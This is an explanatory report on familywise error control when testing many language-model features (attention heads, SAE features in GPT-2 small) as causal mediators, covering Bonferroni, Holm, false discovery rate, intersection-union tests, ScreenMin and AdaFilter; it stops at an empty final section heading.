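# Screening before testing: familywise error control in the search for features that causally mediate a model's behaviour

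## Why is it risky to test thousands of a model's features at once?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A language model has thousands to millions of these parts, and much of the work is finding the few that cause a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To do this, researchers change a part and measure the effect on the output. Each experiment is a statistical test, which can give a positive result by chance even when the part has no effect. This is tolerable over a handful of tests, but with a 5% false positive rate, twenty thousand tests can produce a thousand false findings.

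Geneticists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they search many measurements for the ones that carry an effect from cause to outcome, such as the chemical marks on DNA through which smoking might raise the risk of lung cancer. Statisticians have developed procedures for these searches that limit the probability of reporting even one false finding. Limiting this probability is called familywise error control.

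### Features, and a task to test them on

In this report, a feature is any internal variable of a model whose causal role researchers test. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the kinds they have tried. A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's output. An attention head is a larger unit that moves information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, for a total of 144.

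Concepts that a person would recognise often don't correspond to single neurons, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers it computes for a given text) as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is an SAE feature, and most features are inactive on any given word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for each of the model's twelve layers. Each SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 numbers it decomposes. Testing them all would mean testing 294,912 candidates, even though GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

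Many of the experiments on GPT-2 small use one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated these prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

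They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. A difference of zero means the model has no preference between Mary and John. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The logit difference ignores every other word the model might produce. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as solved only if the model's continuation began with the right name, and the model solved 79.7% of their 300 prompts.

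### Intervening on a feature

A feature can be active whenever the model shows some behaviour and still contribute nothing to it. To find out, researchers intervene.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. The crudest version sets the feature to zero, which for an SAE feature means subtracting its direction, scaled by how active it is, from the layer's activations. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later parts of the network may depend on the feature's usual level, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the feature's value with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the grammar of the IOI sentences but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name belongs in that place but not which name had appeared twice.

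Activation patching swaps in the feature's value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps, which on the IOI task go roughly like this:

1. Run the model on an altered prompt, with "Mary gave a drink to" in the second half, and record the output of one attention head.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite that head's output with the recorded one.
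3. Read off the new logit difference and compare it with the old.

The prompts differ only in who does the giving, so a fall in the score means the head deals with that difference. Ablation is less specific, since it can lower the model's performance if the head matters for anything in the sentence, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations. Copying the head's value from the altered prompt into the original shows whether its normal value is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt shows whether that value is enough to restore it. The two tests can give different results.

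### What happens over 24,576 tests

Suppose a researcher ablates one feature on a few hundred IOI prompts, and the logit difference rises a little on some and falls a little on others. The null hypothesis is that the feature has no effect on average over all prompts of this kind. The p-value is the probability that a random choice of prompts would produce an average change at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The researcher fixes a threshold in advance, conventionally 0.05, and rejects the null when the p-value is at or below it. With that threshold, the probability of rejecting a true null is at most 5%. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. A test with low power often misses real effects, so its failure to reject the null is poor evidence that the feature does nothing.

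Suppose the researcher does this for every feature of one SAE. The 24,576 hypotheses tested together form a family. If no feature has any effect, and each test rejects a true null exactly 5% of the time, the expected number of rejections is 24,576 × 0.05, or about 1,229, all of them false. Dependence among the features changes how widely the number of rejections varies around this average, but not the average itself, because expectations add up regardless of dependence.

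The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in a family of tests. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives the FWER for N independent tests of true nulls at threshold α as 1 − (1 − α)^N. At α = 0.05, it exceeds 50% with 14 tests and 99% with 90, and is practically 100% with 24,576.

The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and a standard analysis tests each voxel for a response to a stimulus. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared active, several of them in a cluster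 inside the brain cavity. Noise alone would be expected to produce about eight, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels are correlated. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a very lenient error rate of 0.25.

The salmon study used humour to criticise brain-imaging research that didn't correct for multiple tests. In the journal version, published in 2010, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had made such corrections. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 papers had, as had 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blog post, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

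Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) extend the salmon example to neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random, untrained weights and found several directions in its activations that correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. They also argue that interpretability has a worse problem than neuroscience had with the salmon, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Correcting for the number of tests limits the false positives that come from running many tests, but it doesn't help choose between those explanations.

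### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni procedure. With m hypotheses in the family, reject only those with a p-value of at most α/m. For 24,576 features and α = 0.05 the threshold drops to about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. The proof that this keeps the FWER at or below α takes two lines. Write m₀ for the number of true nulls:

P(some true null has p ≤ α/m) ≤ sum over the true nulls of P(p ≤ α/m)

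≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The first line is Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds however the events are related, so the Bonferroni procedure needs no assumption about how the tests depend on one another. This matters for a neural network, where features in one layer feed the features in the next. But the procedure is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If all 24,576 features were exact copies of one another, there would be only one test, 0.05 would be the right threshold, and Bonferroni would be about 25,000 times too strict.

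*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a procedure that has more power than Bonferroni and still keeps the familywise error rate at or below α. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and rejects every null hypothesis before that point. Until its first false rejection, the procedure has rejected only false nulls, of which there are m − m₀, so the threshold at that rejection is at most α/m₀. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any of the m₀ true nulls has a p-value below α/m₀ is at most α. Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. In Holm's example of ten tests, four with very large effects and two with moderate ones, the probability of detecting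 both moderate effects rises from 0.439 to 0.565.

In a family of 24,576 tests, Holm's method gains little over Bonferroni's unless a large share of the null hypotheses are false. After 145 rejections, for example, its significance threshold has risen by only 0.6%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, questioned whether researchers always need protection against even a single error, and proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. If R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones, the FWER is the probability that V is at least 1, and the FDR is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when there are no rejections. When every null is true, every rejection is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the FDR is at most the FWER, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can reject more hypotheses. Their procedure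 finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × α/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

Their worked example comes from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack, with 15 outcomes to compare. These are the five smallest p-values, with the threshold each would have to meet at α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
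|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni and Holm both reject three null hypotheses. The FDR procedure also rejects a fourth, the one about deaths. Whether to accept that finding depends on how serious a mistake would be. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the FDR for drawing up lists of leads, where a few false ones do little harm, and the FWER where one false rejection is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. A researcher who names a particular feature as the cause of a behaviour, and perhaps plans to edit the model on that basis, is closer to the second situation. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also assumes that the tests are independent, which Bonferroni and Holm do not require.

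### The case for a shortlist

Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied Holm's procedure to a full SAE. For each of the 24,576 features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they tested whether it was more or less active on the IOI prompts that the model got wrong, and 146 features passed. The strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys" and fired when the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, so the feature seemed to cause the errors. But when they ablated it, the number of correct answers on those prompts went from three to two. The statistics were sound, but the error guarantee covered only the hypotheses tested, which were about when features fire, so a guarantee about causes would require a family of intervention tests.

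Testing such a family takes a lot of compute. Ablating 24,576 features one at a time on 300 prompts requires over seven million runs of the model for a single layer. The correction also greatly reduces statistical power. If a feature's effect is just large enough for an uncorrected two-sided test at 0.05 to detect it with 80% probability, then by a normal approximation, the probability falls below 3% at the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 tests. Restoring it to 80% takes about four times as many prompts.

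A two-stage procedure can improve the chance of detection by giving every feature a quick score, running the careful test only on a shortlist, and correcting only for the number of features on that list. With 100 features left, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, and the same feature has about a 25% chance of detection if it makes the shortlist. But the correction is invalid if the shortlist is chosen carelessly, for example by using the p-values from the later test. Among 24,576 true nulls, about 12 will have a p-value below 0.0005 by luck, and all of them will make the shortlist and pass the test. *On optimal two-stage testing of multiple mediators* (Djordjilović, Hemerik and Thoresen, 2020) studies a procedure called ScreenMin that avoids this problem and bounds the FWER in large samples, assuming that all the p-values are independent. ScreenMin was designed with genes and diseases in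 mind, and nobody appears to have run it on a language model. A language model's features depend on one another by construction, and researchers usually shortlist them by quite different scores, so it is an open question whether the guarantee carries over.

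## How is "this feature mediates the behaviour" written as a testable hypothesis?

A feature mediates a behaviour if a change in the input changes the feature, and that change then changes the output. Researchers can test the two links separately, input to feature and feature to output, or test the whole path in one experiment. These approaches have different null hypotheses, and ScreenMin applies only when the links are tested separately.

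### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

Let x* be the reference input (no drug) and x the comparison input (drug). Write Z(x) for the mediator's value under input x, and Y(x, z) for the outcome when the input is x and the mediator is z. Y(x) is short for Y(x, Z(x)), the outcome when nobody interferes with the mediator. Pearl's average effects are then:

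- The total effect, E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)], compares giving the drug with withholding it.
- The natural direct effect, E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)], is the effect of giving the drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the level they would take without it.
- The natural indirect effect, E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)], is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

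In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but in other systems they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the total effect is a recovery. Measured from the treated state, however, the indirect effect is the whole recovery, because taking away only the aspirin undoes it. The direction of activation patching can matter for the same reason. Copying a feature's value from the altered prompt into the original measures the indirect effect with the original prompt as the reference input, while copying it the other way uses the altered prompt as the reference.

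Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" as the next word (3.1%) by that of "she" (22.4%) and got about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13, and this proportional change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They also tested attention heads on a different set of sentences, and found that intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

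In those experiments, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the models are not linear. This may not hold for other behaviours. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the indirect effect through a component also includes interactions, meaning how much that component's effect depends on the state of other components. On the IOI task, these interactions hid some of GPT-2's components and made others look more important than they were.

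### The union null

Epidemiologists can rarely set a mediator to a value of their choice, so they usually estimate the two links from data. Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, give the conventional pair of regressions for an exposure A, a candidate mediator M and an outcome Y:

M = δ₀ + δA + background variables + noise

Y = β₀ + βM + β_A A + background variables + noise

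The coefficient δ measures the link from exposure to mediator, and β measures the link from mediator to outcome among people with the same exposure. In this linear model the indirect effect of a one-unit change in exposure is the product δβ, which is zero if either coefficient is zero.

For candidate i, let H_i1 be the hypothesis that the first link is absent and H_i2 the hypothesis that the second is absent. Djordjilović and colleagues write the null hypothesis of no mediation as H_i = H_i1 ∪ H_i2. This is the union null, and it is true if either link is missing or both are. Each candidate is in one of four states, illustrated here with hypothetical features on the IOI task:

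| Does the input change the feature? | Does the feature change the output? | Union null | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | True | A feature that is active only on computer code |
| Yes | No | True | A feature that depends on who gives the drink, but that no later layer uses |
| No | Yes | True | A feature that makes a name likely as the next word, whoever gives the drink |
| Yes | Yes | False | A head that passes on which name appeared twice |

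Strictly, H_i2 should concern the link between a candidate and the outcome given all the other candidates. This link is hard to estimate with thousands of candidates and a few hundred subjects, so researchers usually fit the second regression to one candidate at a time. A variable that merely correlates with a true mediator can then seem to affect the outcome. Ablation avoids this problem because it changes the feature without changing the features correlated with it.

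### The larger of the two p-values

The intersection-union test takes a p-value for each link, p₁ and p₂, and rejects the union null at level t only if both are at or below t. This is the same as comparing the larger one, p̄ = max(p₁, p₂), with t.

For p̄ to be a valid p-value, the probability that it falls at or below t must be at most t whenever the union null is true. The proof is short. If the union null is true, at least one of the two links is absent. Call the p-value for that link p_k. The maximum can't be at or below t unless p_k is too, so

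P(p̄ ≤ t) ≤ P(p_k ≤ t) ≤ t.

The test is valid however the two p-values are related. It also needs no correction for running two tests per feature. According to *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), this is because the researcher has only one opportunity to wrongly reject the union null, since a single significant result isn't enough to reject it. *Familial inference* (2022) credits the test to Berger, who introduced it in 1982.

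The bound cannot be tightened without further information. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that the error rate can reach exactly α. This happens when one link is so strong that its test practically always rejects, so the result depends entirely on the test for the missing link.

The older Sobel test divides an estimate of the product δβ by an approximate standard error. According to *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* (2022), the maximum always gives a smaller p-value than the Sobel test in finite samples, and so has more power.

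### What happens when both links are absent

The maximum has a weakness in the state that most candidates are probably in. If both links are absent, and the two p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, then

P(p̄ ≤ t) = P(p₁ ≤ t) × P(p₂ ≤ t) = t².

At a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects 0.25% of nulls in which both links are absent, instead of 5%. A Bonferroni correction makes the gap much wider. For an SAE with 24,576 features, the corrected threshold is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. If every feature lacks both links, each has a probability of about 4.1 × 10⁻¹² of passing. By Boole's inequality, the FWER is then at most 24,576 times that, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with the 5% the researcher was willing to accept.

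This wasted allowance reduces power. If the researcher knew that every true null lacked both links, a threshold of about 0.0014, roughly 700 times the Bonferroni threshold, would keep the FWER at 5%, since 0.0014² is roughly 0.05/24,576. But this threshold would be unsafe if some features had one strong link. Each such feature would have a 0.14% chance of passing, so with 100 of them, if they were independent, the probability of at least one false finding among them would be about 13%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions a proposal to raise the threshold for each link to compensate for the test's low power, which carries the same risk.

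The test can also miss a feature when both links are real. If each link has an 80% chance of passing at a given threshold, and the two results are independent, the feature has a 64% chance of passing both.

The same weakness affects a study with only one candidate mediator, but *Optimal tests of the composite null hypothesis arising in mediation analysis* (2021) points out that it is easier to see with thousands of candidates, because researchers can plot the p-values and notice that too few are small. Xu and Chan describe three methods that estimate what share of candidates is in each state and adjust the test to match, but these control the FDR. ScreenMin controls the FWER and uses each candidate's smaller p-value to discard those that seem to lack both links.

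### Measuring the whole path at once

The regressions give the indirect effect only if nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome, and randomising the exposure doesn't guarantee this. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the reports changed students' tolerance of the Klan by changing their concern for public order. They could randomise the reports but not the students' concern for order, and a student's political ideology might affect both that concern and tolerance of the Klan. The regressions assume that, among students who saw the same report and had the same measured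 background, concern for order was as good as random. No experiment of this kind can test that assumption directly.

Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty because they typically record only a tiny proportion of a brain's neurons, and the unrecorded ones may drive both the recorded activity and the behaviour (Jones and Kording, 2019, *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*).

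An interpretability researcher can set both the input and the feature, and can run the same prompt as often as necessary. This isn't possible with human subjects. The closest equivalent is the crossover design in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013). The experimenter gives a subject one treatment and records the mediator, then gives the opposite treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The design works only if the first round doesn't affect the second, which is often doubtful for people. A model with fixed weights avoids this problem because it retains nothing from the previous prompt unless someone feeds it back in.

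Activation patching follows the same plan, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as an application of causal mediation analysis. When the feature in original prompt j takes its value from the altered prompt, the logit difference changes by

d_j = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*),

which is the indirect effect for that prompt. The null hypothesis is that d_j averages zero over all prompts of this kind, and a single test of the mean gives a single p-value. There is no need to take a maximum. If the input doesn't change the feature, the patch replaces a value with itself and d_j is zero. If the output doesn't depend on the feature, d_j is zero again. The t² problem doesn't arise, because there is only one p-value per feature.

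Comparing a feature's activations and then ablating it tests the two links in a mediation claim. The comparison tests whether the feature responds to the input, and the ablation tests whether the output responds to the feature. A claim of mediation needs both p-values to be small. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's "cryptographic keys" feature stood out in a comparison of activity, but its ablation result would have excluded it from a list of mediators.

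Interpretability researchers often use "indirect effect" for both kinds of experiment. The formula in the survey by Mueller and colleagues compares the output before and after replacing a feature's value with its value on another prompt, with an average or with zero. Only the value from the matching altered prompt gives Pearl's indirect effect. Zero ablation does not change the input, so it measures only the second link.

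### Two real links and no mediated effect

Even when a two-link test correctly finds both links, the feature may not be a mediator. Suppose we test a feature on 200 prompts, half from template A and half from template B. On template A, the altered input switches the feature off, but the output doesn't depend on the feature. On template B, the feature has the same value whichever input the model receives, and each unit of its activity adds 0.5 to the logit difference.

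| | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's value, original prompt | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature's value, altered prompt | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Change in logit difference when the feature is set to zero | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Change when it is set to 1, the average over altered prompts | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Change when it is set to its value on the matching altered prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

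The altered input lowers the feature by 2 on average, and ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on average. Both averages are about 14 standard errors from zero, so the larger p-value would be well below the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features. Rejecting the null is not a statistical error, since both average effects are nonzero. But no single prompt has both effects, so the indirect effect is zero on every prompt.

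The fourth row shows that mean ablation can also mislead if the average mixes different kinds of prompt. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves a related result for a measure that replaces each subject's own mediator value with a random draw from the mediator's distribution under the other exposure. In Miles's counterexample, the exposure changes the mediator in some people and the mediator changes the outcome in others, so nobody has a mediated effect, yet the measure isn't zero.

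The average links can even suggest the wrong sign for the indirect effect. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives a case in which both average links are +0.2 and the indirect effect is −0.2. *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) warns that the sign can reverse even when the estimate of each link is unbiased, and recommends splitting the data into more uniform groups. In the example above, analysing the two templates separately would reveal the problem.

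Splitting the data doesn't help if both links exist on every prompt but over different ranges of the feature's values. Suppose the altered input lowers a feature from 6 to 4, and later layers respond only to whether it is above zero. The altered input changes the feature and zero ablation changes the output, but the drop from 6 to 4 has no effect on the output.

It is hard to say how common these cases are. Miles quotes two epidemiologists who expected the two groups of people to be completely separate only in "extremely unusual settings". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, is more pessimistic about neural networks, arguing that if an input affects a feature and the feature affects the output, it doesn't generally follow that the input affects the output, unless the feature is a bottleneck that the information must pass through. There is little reason to expect single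 neurons, heads or SAE features to be bottlenecks, since many paths run around each of them.

Patching from the matching prompt avoids these false positives but can miss real effects. If a feature raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average indirect effect is zero, and a test of that average cannot detect the feature's effects on individual prompts.

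Patching also takes many more model runs than comparing activations. An activation comparison on 300 pairs of prompts gives a p-value for every feature in a layer after 600 runs, whereas patching takes a separate run for every feature on every prompt. A researcher could therefore run the comparison first and patch only the features that pass. But ScreenMin screens on the smaller of two p-values, and one-step patching gives only one per feature. To use ScreenMin as published, the researcher would have to test the two links separately and accept that a feature can pass without carrying any effect from input to output.

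## How does ScreenMin control the familywise error rate, and what power does it gain?

ScreenMin uses a feature's smaller p-value to decide whether to test it, and its larger p-value to decide whether it is a mediator. *Global Test for High-dimensional Mediation* (Djordjilović, Page and colleagues, 2019) introduced the procedure for groups of DNA sites that might carry the effect of smoking on lung cancer, and proved that it controls the familywise error rate only for large samples. The later paper, *On optimal two-stage testing of multiple mediators*, shows that the procedure can slightly exceed its target error rate in samples of ordinary size, and explains how to choose the screening threshold to prevent this.

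### The two steps

Each of m features has two p-values, one for each link, such as those from an activation comparison and an ablation. The researcher then:

1. chooses a screening threshold c;
2. keeps every feature whose smaller p-value is at most c, and counts them (S is the set that passes and |S| its size);
3. rejects the union null for each feature in S whose larger p-value is at most α/|S|.

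With the default screening threshold, c = α/m (the ordinary Bonferroni threshold), ScreenMin rejects everything that Bonferroni would reject. If a feature's larger p-value is at most α/m, then its smaller one is too, so the feature passes the screen and is tested at a threshold no stricter than α/m. The testing threshold is usually far more lenient. If 13 of 149 candidates pass, the larger p-value of each must be at most 0.0038 for rejection, whereas Bonferroni would require 0.00034.

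ScreenMin reduces the multiple-testing correction, but it does not reduce the amount of computation. It screens each feature by the smaller of its two p-values, so the researcher needs both and has to run an ablation test on every feature before screening.

### Why the same data can serve both steps

Choosing a shortlist using the p-values from the later test normally makes the multiple-testing correction invalid. ScreenMin mostly avoids this problem because the p-value that puts a false candidate on the shortlist is usually not the one that determines its test result.

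Suppose a feature responds strongly to the input but has no effect on the output. Its first p-value is almost certain to be below c, so the feature passes the screen whatever its second p-value is. The second p-value is uniformly distributed and independent of the first, so it stays uniform among the features that pass. The test then rejects with probability α/|S|, the intended level. Whenever the union null is true, at least one of the two links is absent, and its p-value is uniformly distributed and independent of the other.

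The argument requires a feature's two p-values to be independent. Djordjilović and colleagues note that they are independent if both regression models are correct. An unmeasured variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome can make them dependent. The proofs also assume independence between features.

The reasoning has a gap when a feature's real link is weak. The feature may fail the screen on that link and pass only because the p-value for its absent link is tiny by chance. The test then depends on the real link's p-value instead of the absent link's, and the real link's tends to be small.

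Lemma 1 in Djordjilović and colleagues gives the size of this effect. Let F(x) be the probability that the p-value for a real link is at most x, which is the power of that link's test at threshold x. For a feature with exactly one real link, and a testing threshold u no smaller than c, the probability of rejection after passing the screen is

P₀(u, c) = [c F(u) + u F(c) − c F(c)] / [F(c) + c − c F(c)].

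The denominator is the probability that at least one p-value is at most c. The numerator is the probability that both are at most u, minus the probability that both lie between c and u. For the test to be valid after screening, P₀(u, c) should be at most u. Some rearranging shows that it exceeds u exactly when

[F(u) − F(c)] / [1 − F(c)] > u.

The left side is the probability that a real link's p-value is at most u, given that the link missed the screen. For a moderately strong link, this probability is much larger than u. For a very strong link, it is also larger than u, but so few of those links miss the screen that P₀ is almost equal to u.

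If both links are absent, the lemma gives a probability of (2u − c)/(2 − c), which never exceeds u and is close to u when c is much smaller than u. Without screening, the probability would be u². Screening therefore removes most of the conservativeness that makes the larger p-value such a weak test. Features with neither link pass the screen with a probability of only about 2c, and the few that pass are tested at nearly the stated error rate.

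### Where finite-sample control fails

The 2019 theorem guarantees familywise error control asymptotically. As the sample grows, the tests for real links become so powerful that nearly all of them pass the screen, and the gap disappears. The gap can remain in smaller samples.

Djordjilović and colleagues prove this with an example of ten candidates. Each has one real link and one absent link, so any rejection is false. The test statistic for a real link is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, α is 0.05, and the screening threshold is the default 0.005. Each candidate passes the screen with probability 0.29, and the exact FWER is 0.055, which is above α.

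Suppose three candidates pass. Each then faces a testing threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167. At this signal strength F(0.005) is 0.282 and F(0.0167) is 0.449, and Lemma 1 gives

P₀ = (0.00225 + 0.00471 − 0.00141) / 0.286 ≈ 0.0194.

The excess comes from very few candidates. About 98.7% of those that pass the screen do so on their real link, and the test rejects them at the correct rate of 0.0167. The other 1.3% pass only on a lucky p-value for the absent link, and the test rejects 23% of these. The same calculation for other shortlist sizes gives:

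| Candidates that pass | Probability of this number | Testing threshold | Actual rejection probability | Probability of any false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 0.0500 | 0.0556 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 0.0250 | 0.0288 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 0.0167 | 0.0194 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 0.0125 | 0.0145 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 0.0100 | 0.0114 | 5.6% |

The overall rate is a little lower because 3.4% of the time nothing passes, and then no false finding is possible.

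The same split gives an upper bound on the FWER, which follows from the paper's assumptions but isn't one of its stated results. Candidates that pass on the p-value for the other link each have a probability α/|S| of a false rejection. There are at most |S| of them, so they contribute at most α to the expected number of false findings. Every other false finding requires the p-value for an absent link to be at most c, and the expected number of these is at most mc. With the default c = α/m, the total is at most 2α, and so is the FWER. If all the p-values are independent, using the default at 5% therefore keeps the true FWER at or below 10%.

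The actual excess seems to be much smaller. Djordjilović and colleagues simulated 200 hypotheses that all had exactly one real link, the worst case for the default threshold. They generated 20,000 datasets at each of five signal strengths, measured as the mean of the test statistic in standard deviations. The FWER was 5.62% at the weakest signal (3.1) and 5.09% at the strongest (3.9). The standard error of these estimates is about 0.15 percentage points, so the excess is clear at the weakest signal but could be noise at the strongest. Bonferroni's FWER in the same simulations ranged from 1.8% to 3.4%.

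### Making the two thresholds equal

Lemma 1 also suggests a remedy. If the screening and testing thresholds are the same, a p-value that misses the screen also fails the test, so a lucky pass can't lead to a rejection. Setting u = c gives

P₀(c, c) = c × F(c) / [F(c) + c − c F(c)] ≤ c,

because the denominator is at least F(c). In the ten-hypothesis example, with both thresholds at 0.0167, the probability of rejection after screening falls from 0.0194 to 0.0163.

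For a fixed common threshold c, the expected number of false findings is then at most c times the expected number of features that pass the screen. A researcher doesn't know that expected number but can count the features that did pass, |S(c)|. The adaptive threshold is the largest c for which

c × |S(c)| ≤ α.

An analyst can find the threshold by hand by trying α/1, α/2, α/3 and so on, and stopping at the first α/k where the smaller of the two p-values is at most α/k for no more than k features. The analyst then rejects the union null for every feature whose larger p-value is at most α/k.

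This procedure is older than ScreenMin. Wang, Su and colleagues (2016) proposed it as AdaFilter in *Detecting Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures*, to find genes that have an effect in at least r of n independent studies. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who introduced the IOI task.) Mediation is the special case n = r = 2, where the two links take the place of the two studies.

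The bound for a fixed threshold c isn't enough to prove error control, because the data determine the threshold. For each feature j, Wang and colleagues therefore consider the threshold γ_j that the procedure would choose if feature j passed the screen automatically. γ_j depends only on the other features' p-values, so it is independent of feature j's own, and the fixed-threshold bound applies to feature j at γ_j. When feature j does pass the screen, γ_j equals the threshold γ that the procedure uses. Summing the bounds over all the true nulls shows that the expected number of false findings is at most the expected value of γ × |S(γ)|, which is at most α by construction. The probability of at least one false finding can't exceed the expected number, so the FWER is also at most α. This result holds for any sample size, but it requires all the p-values to be independent.

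Oddly, under AdaFilter, stronger evidence for one feature can stop another from being a finding. Suppose α is 0.05, feature A has p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, and feature B has 0.2 and 0.6. Only A passes a screen at 0.05, so the threshold stays at 0.05 and A is a finding. If B's first p-value were 0.04, both features would pass at 0.05, the threshold would drop to 0.025, and A would no longer be a finding, even though its own p-values haven't changed. Wang and colleagues regard this dependence on other features' p-values as the source of the method's power, because features with two large p-values don't count towards the correction.

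Djordjilović and colleagues show that the adaptive threshold is also close to the best available. If a true mediator's two links are equally strong, the probability of detecting it, given |S|, is

- 2F(c)F(α/|S|) − F(c)² if c is at most α/|S|;
- F(α/|S|)² if c is larger.

Once c exceeds the testing threshold, α/|S|, raising it further only makes the shortlist longer and the test stricter, because any feature that would pass the test already passes the screen. Much lower values of c can give more power, but they break the error guarantee. The best valid screening threshold is therefore approximately the value of c that equals α/|S|. Djordjilović and colleagues call the exact solution the oracle threshold, because calculating it requires the proportions of the different kinds of candidate and the strength of their links, which researchers don't know in advance.

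### How much power screening adds

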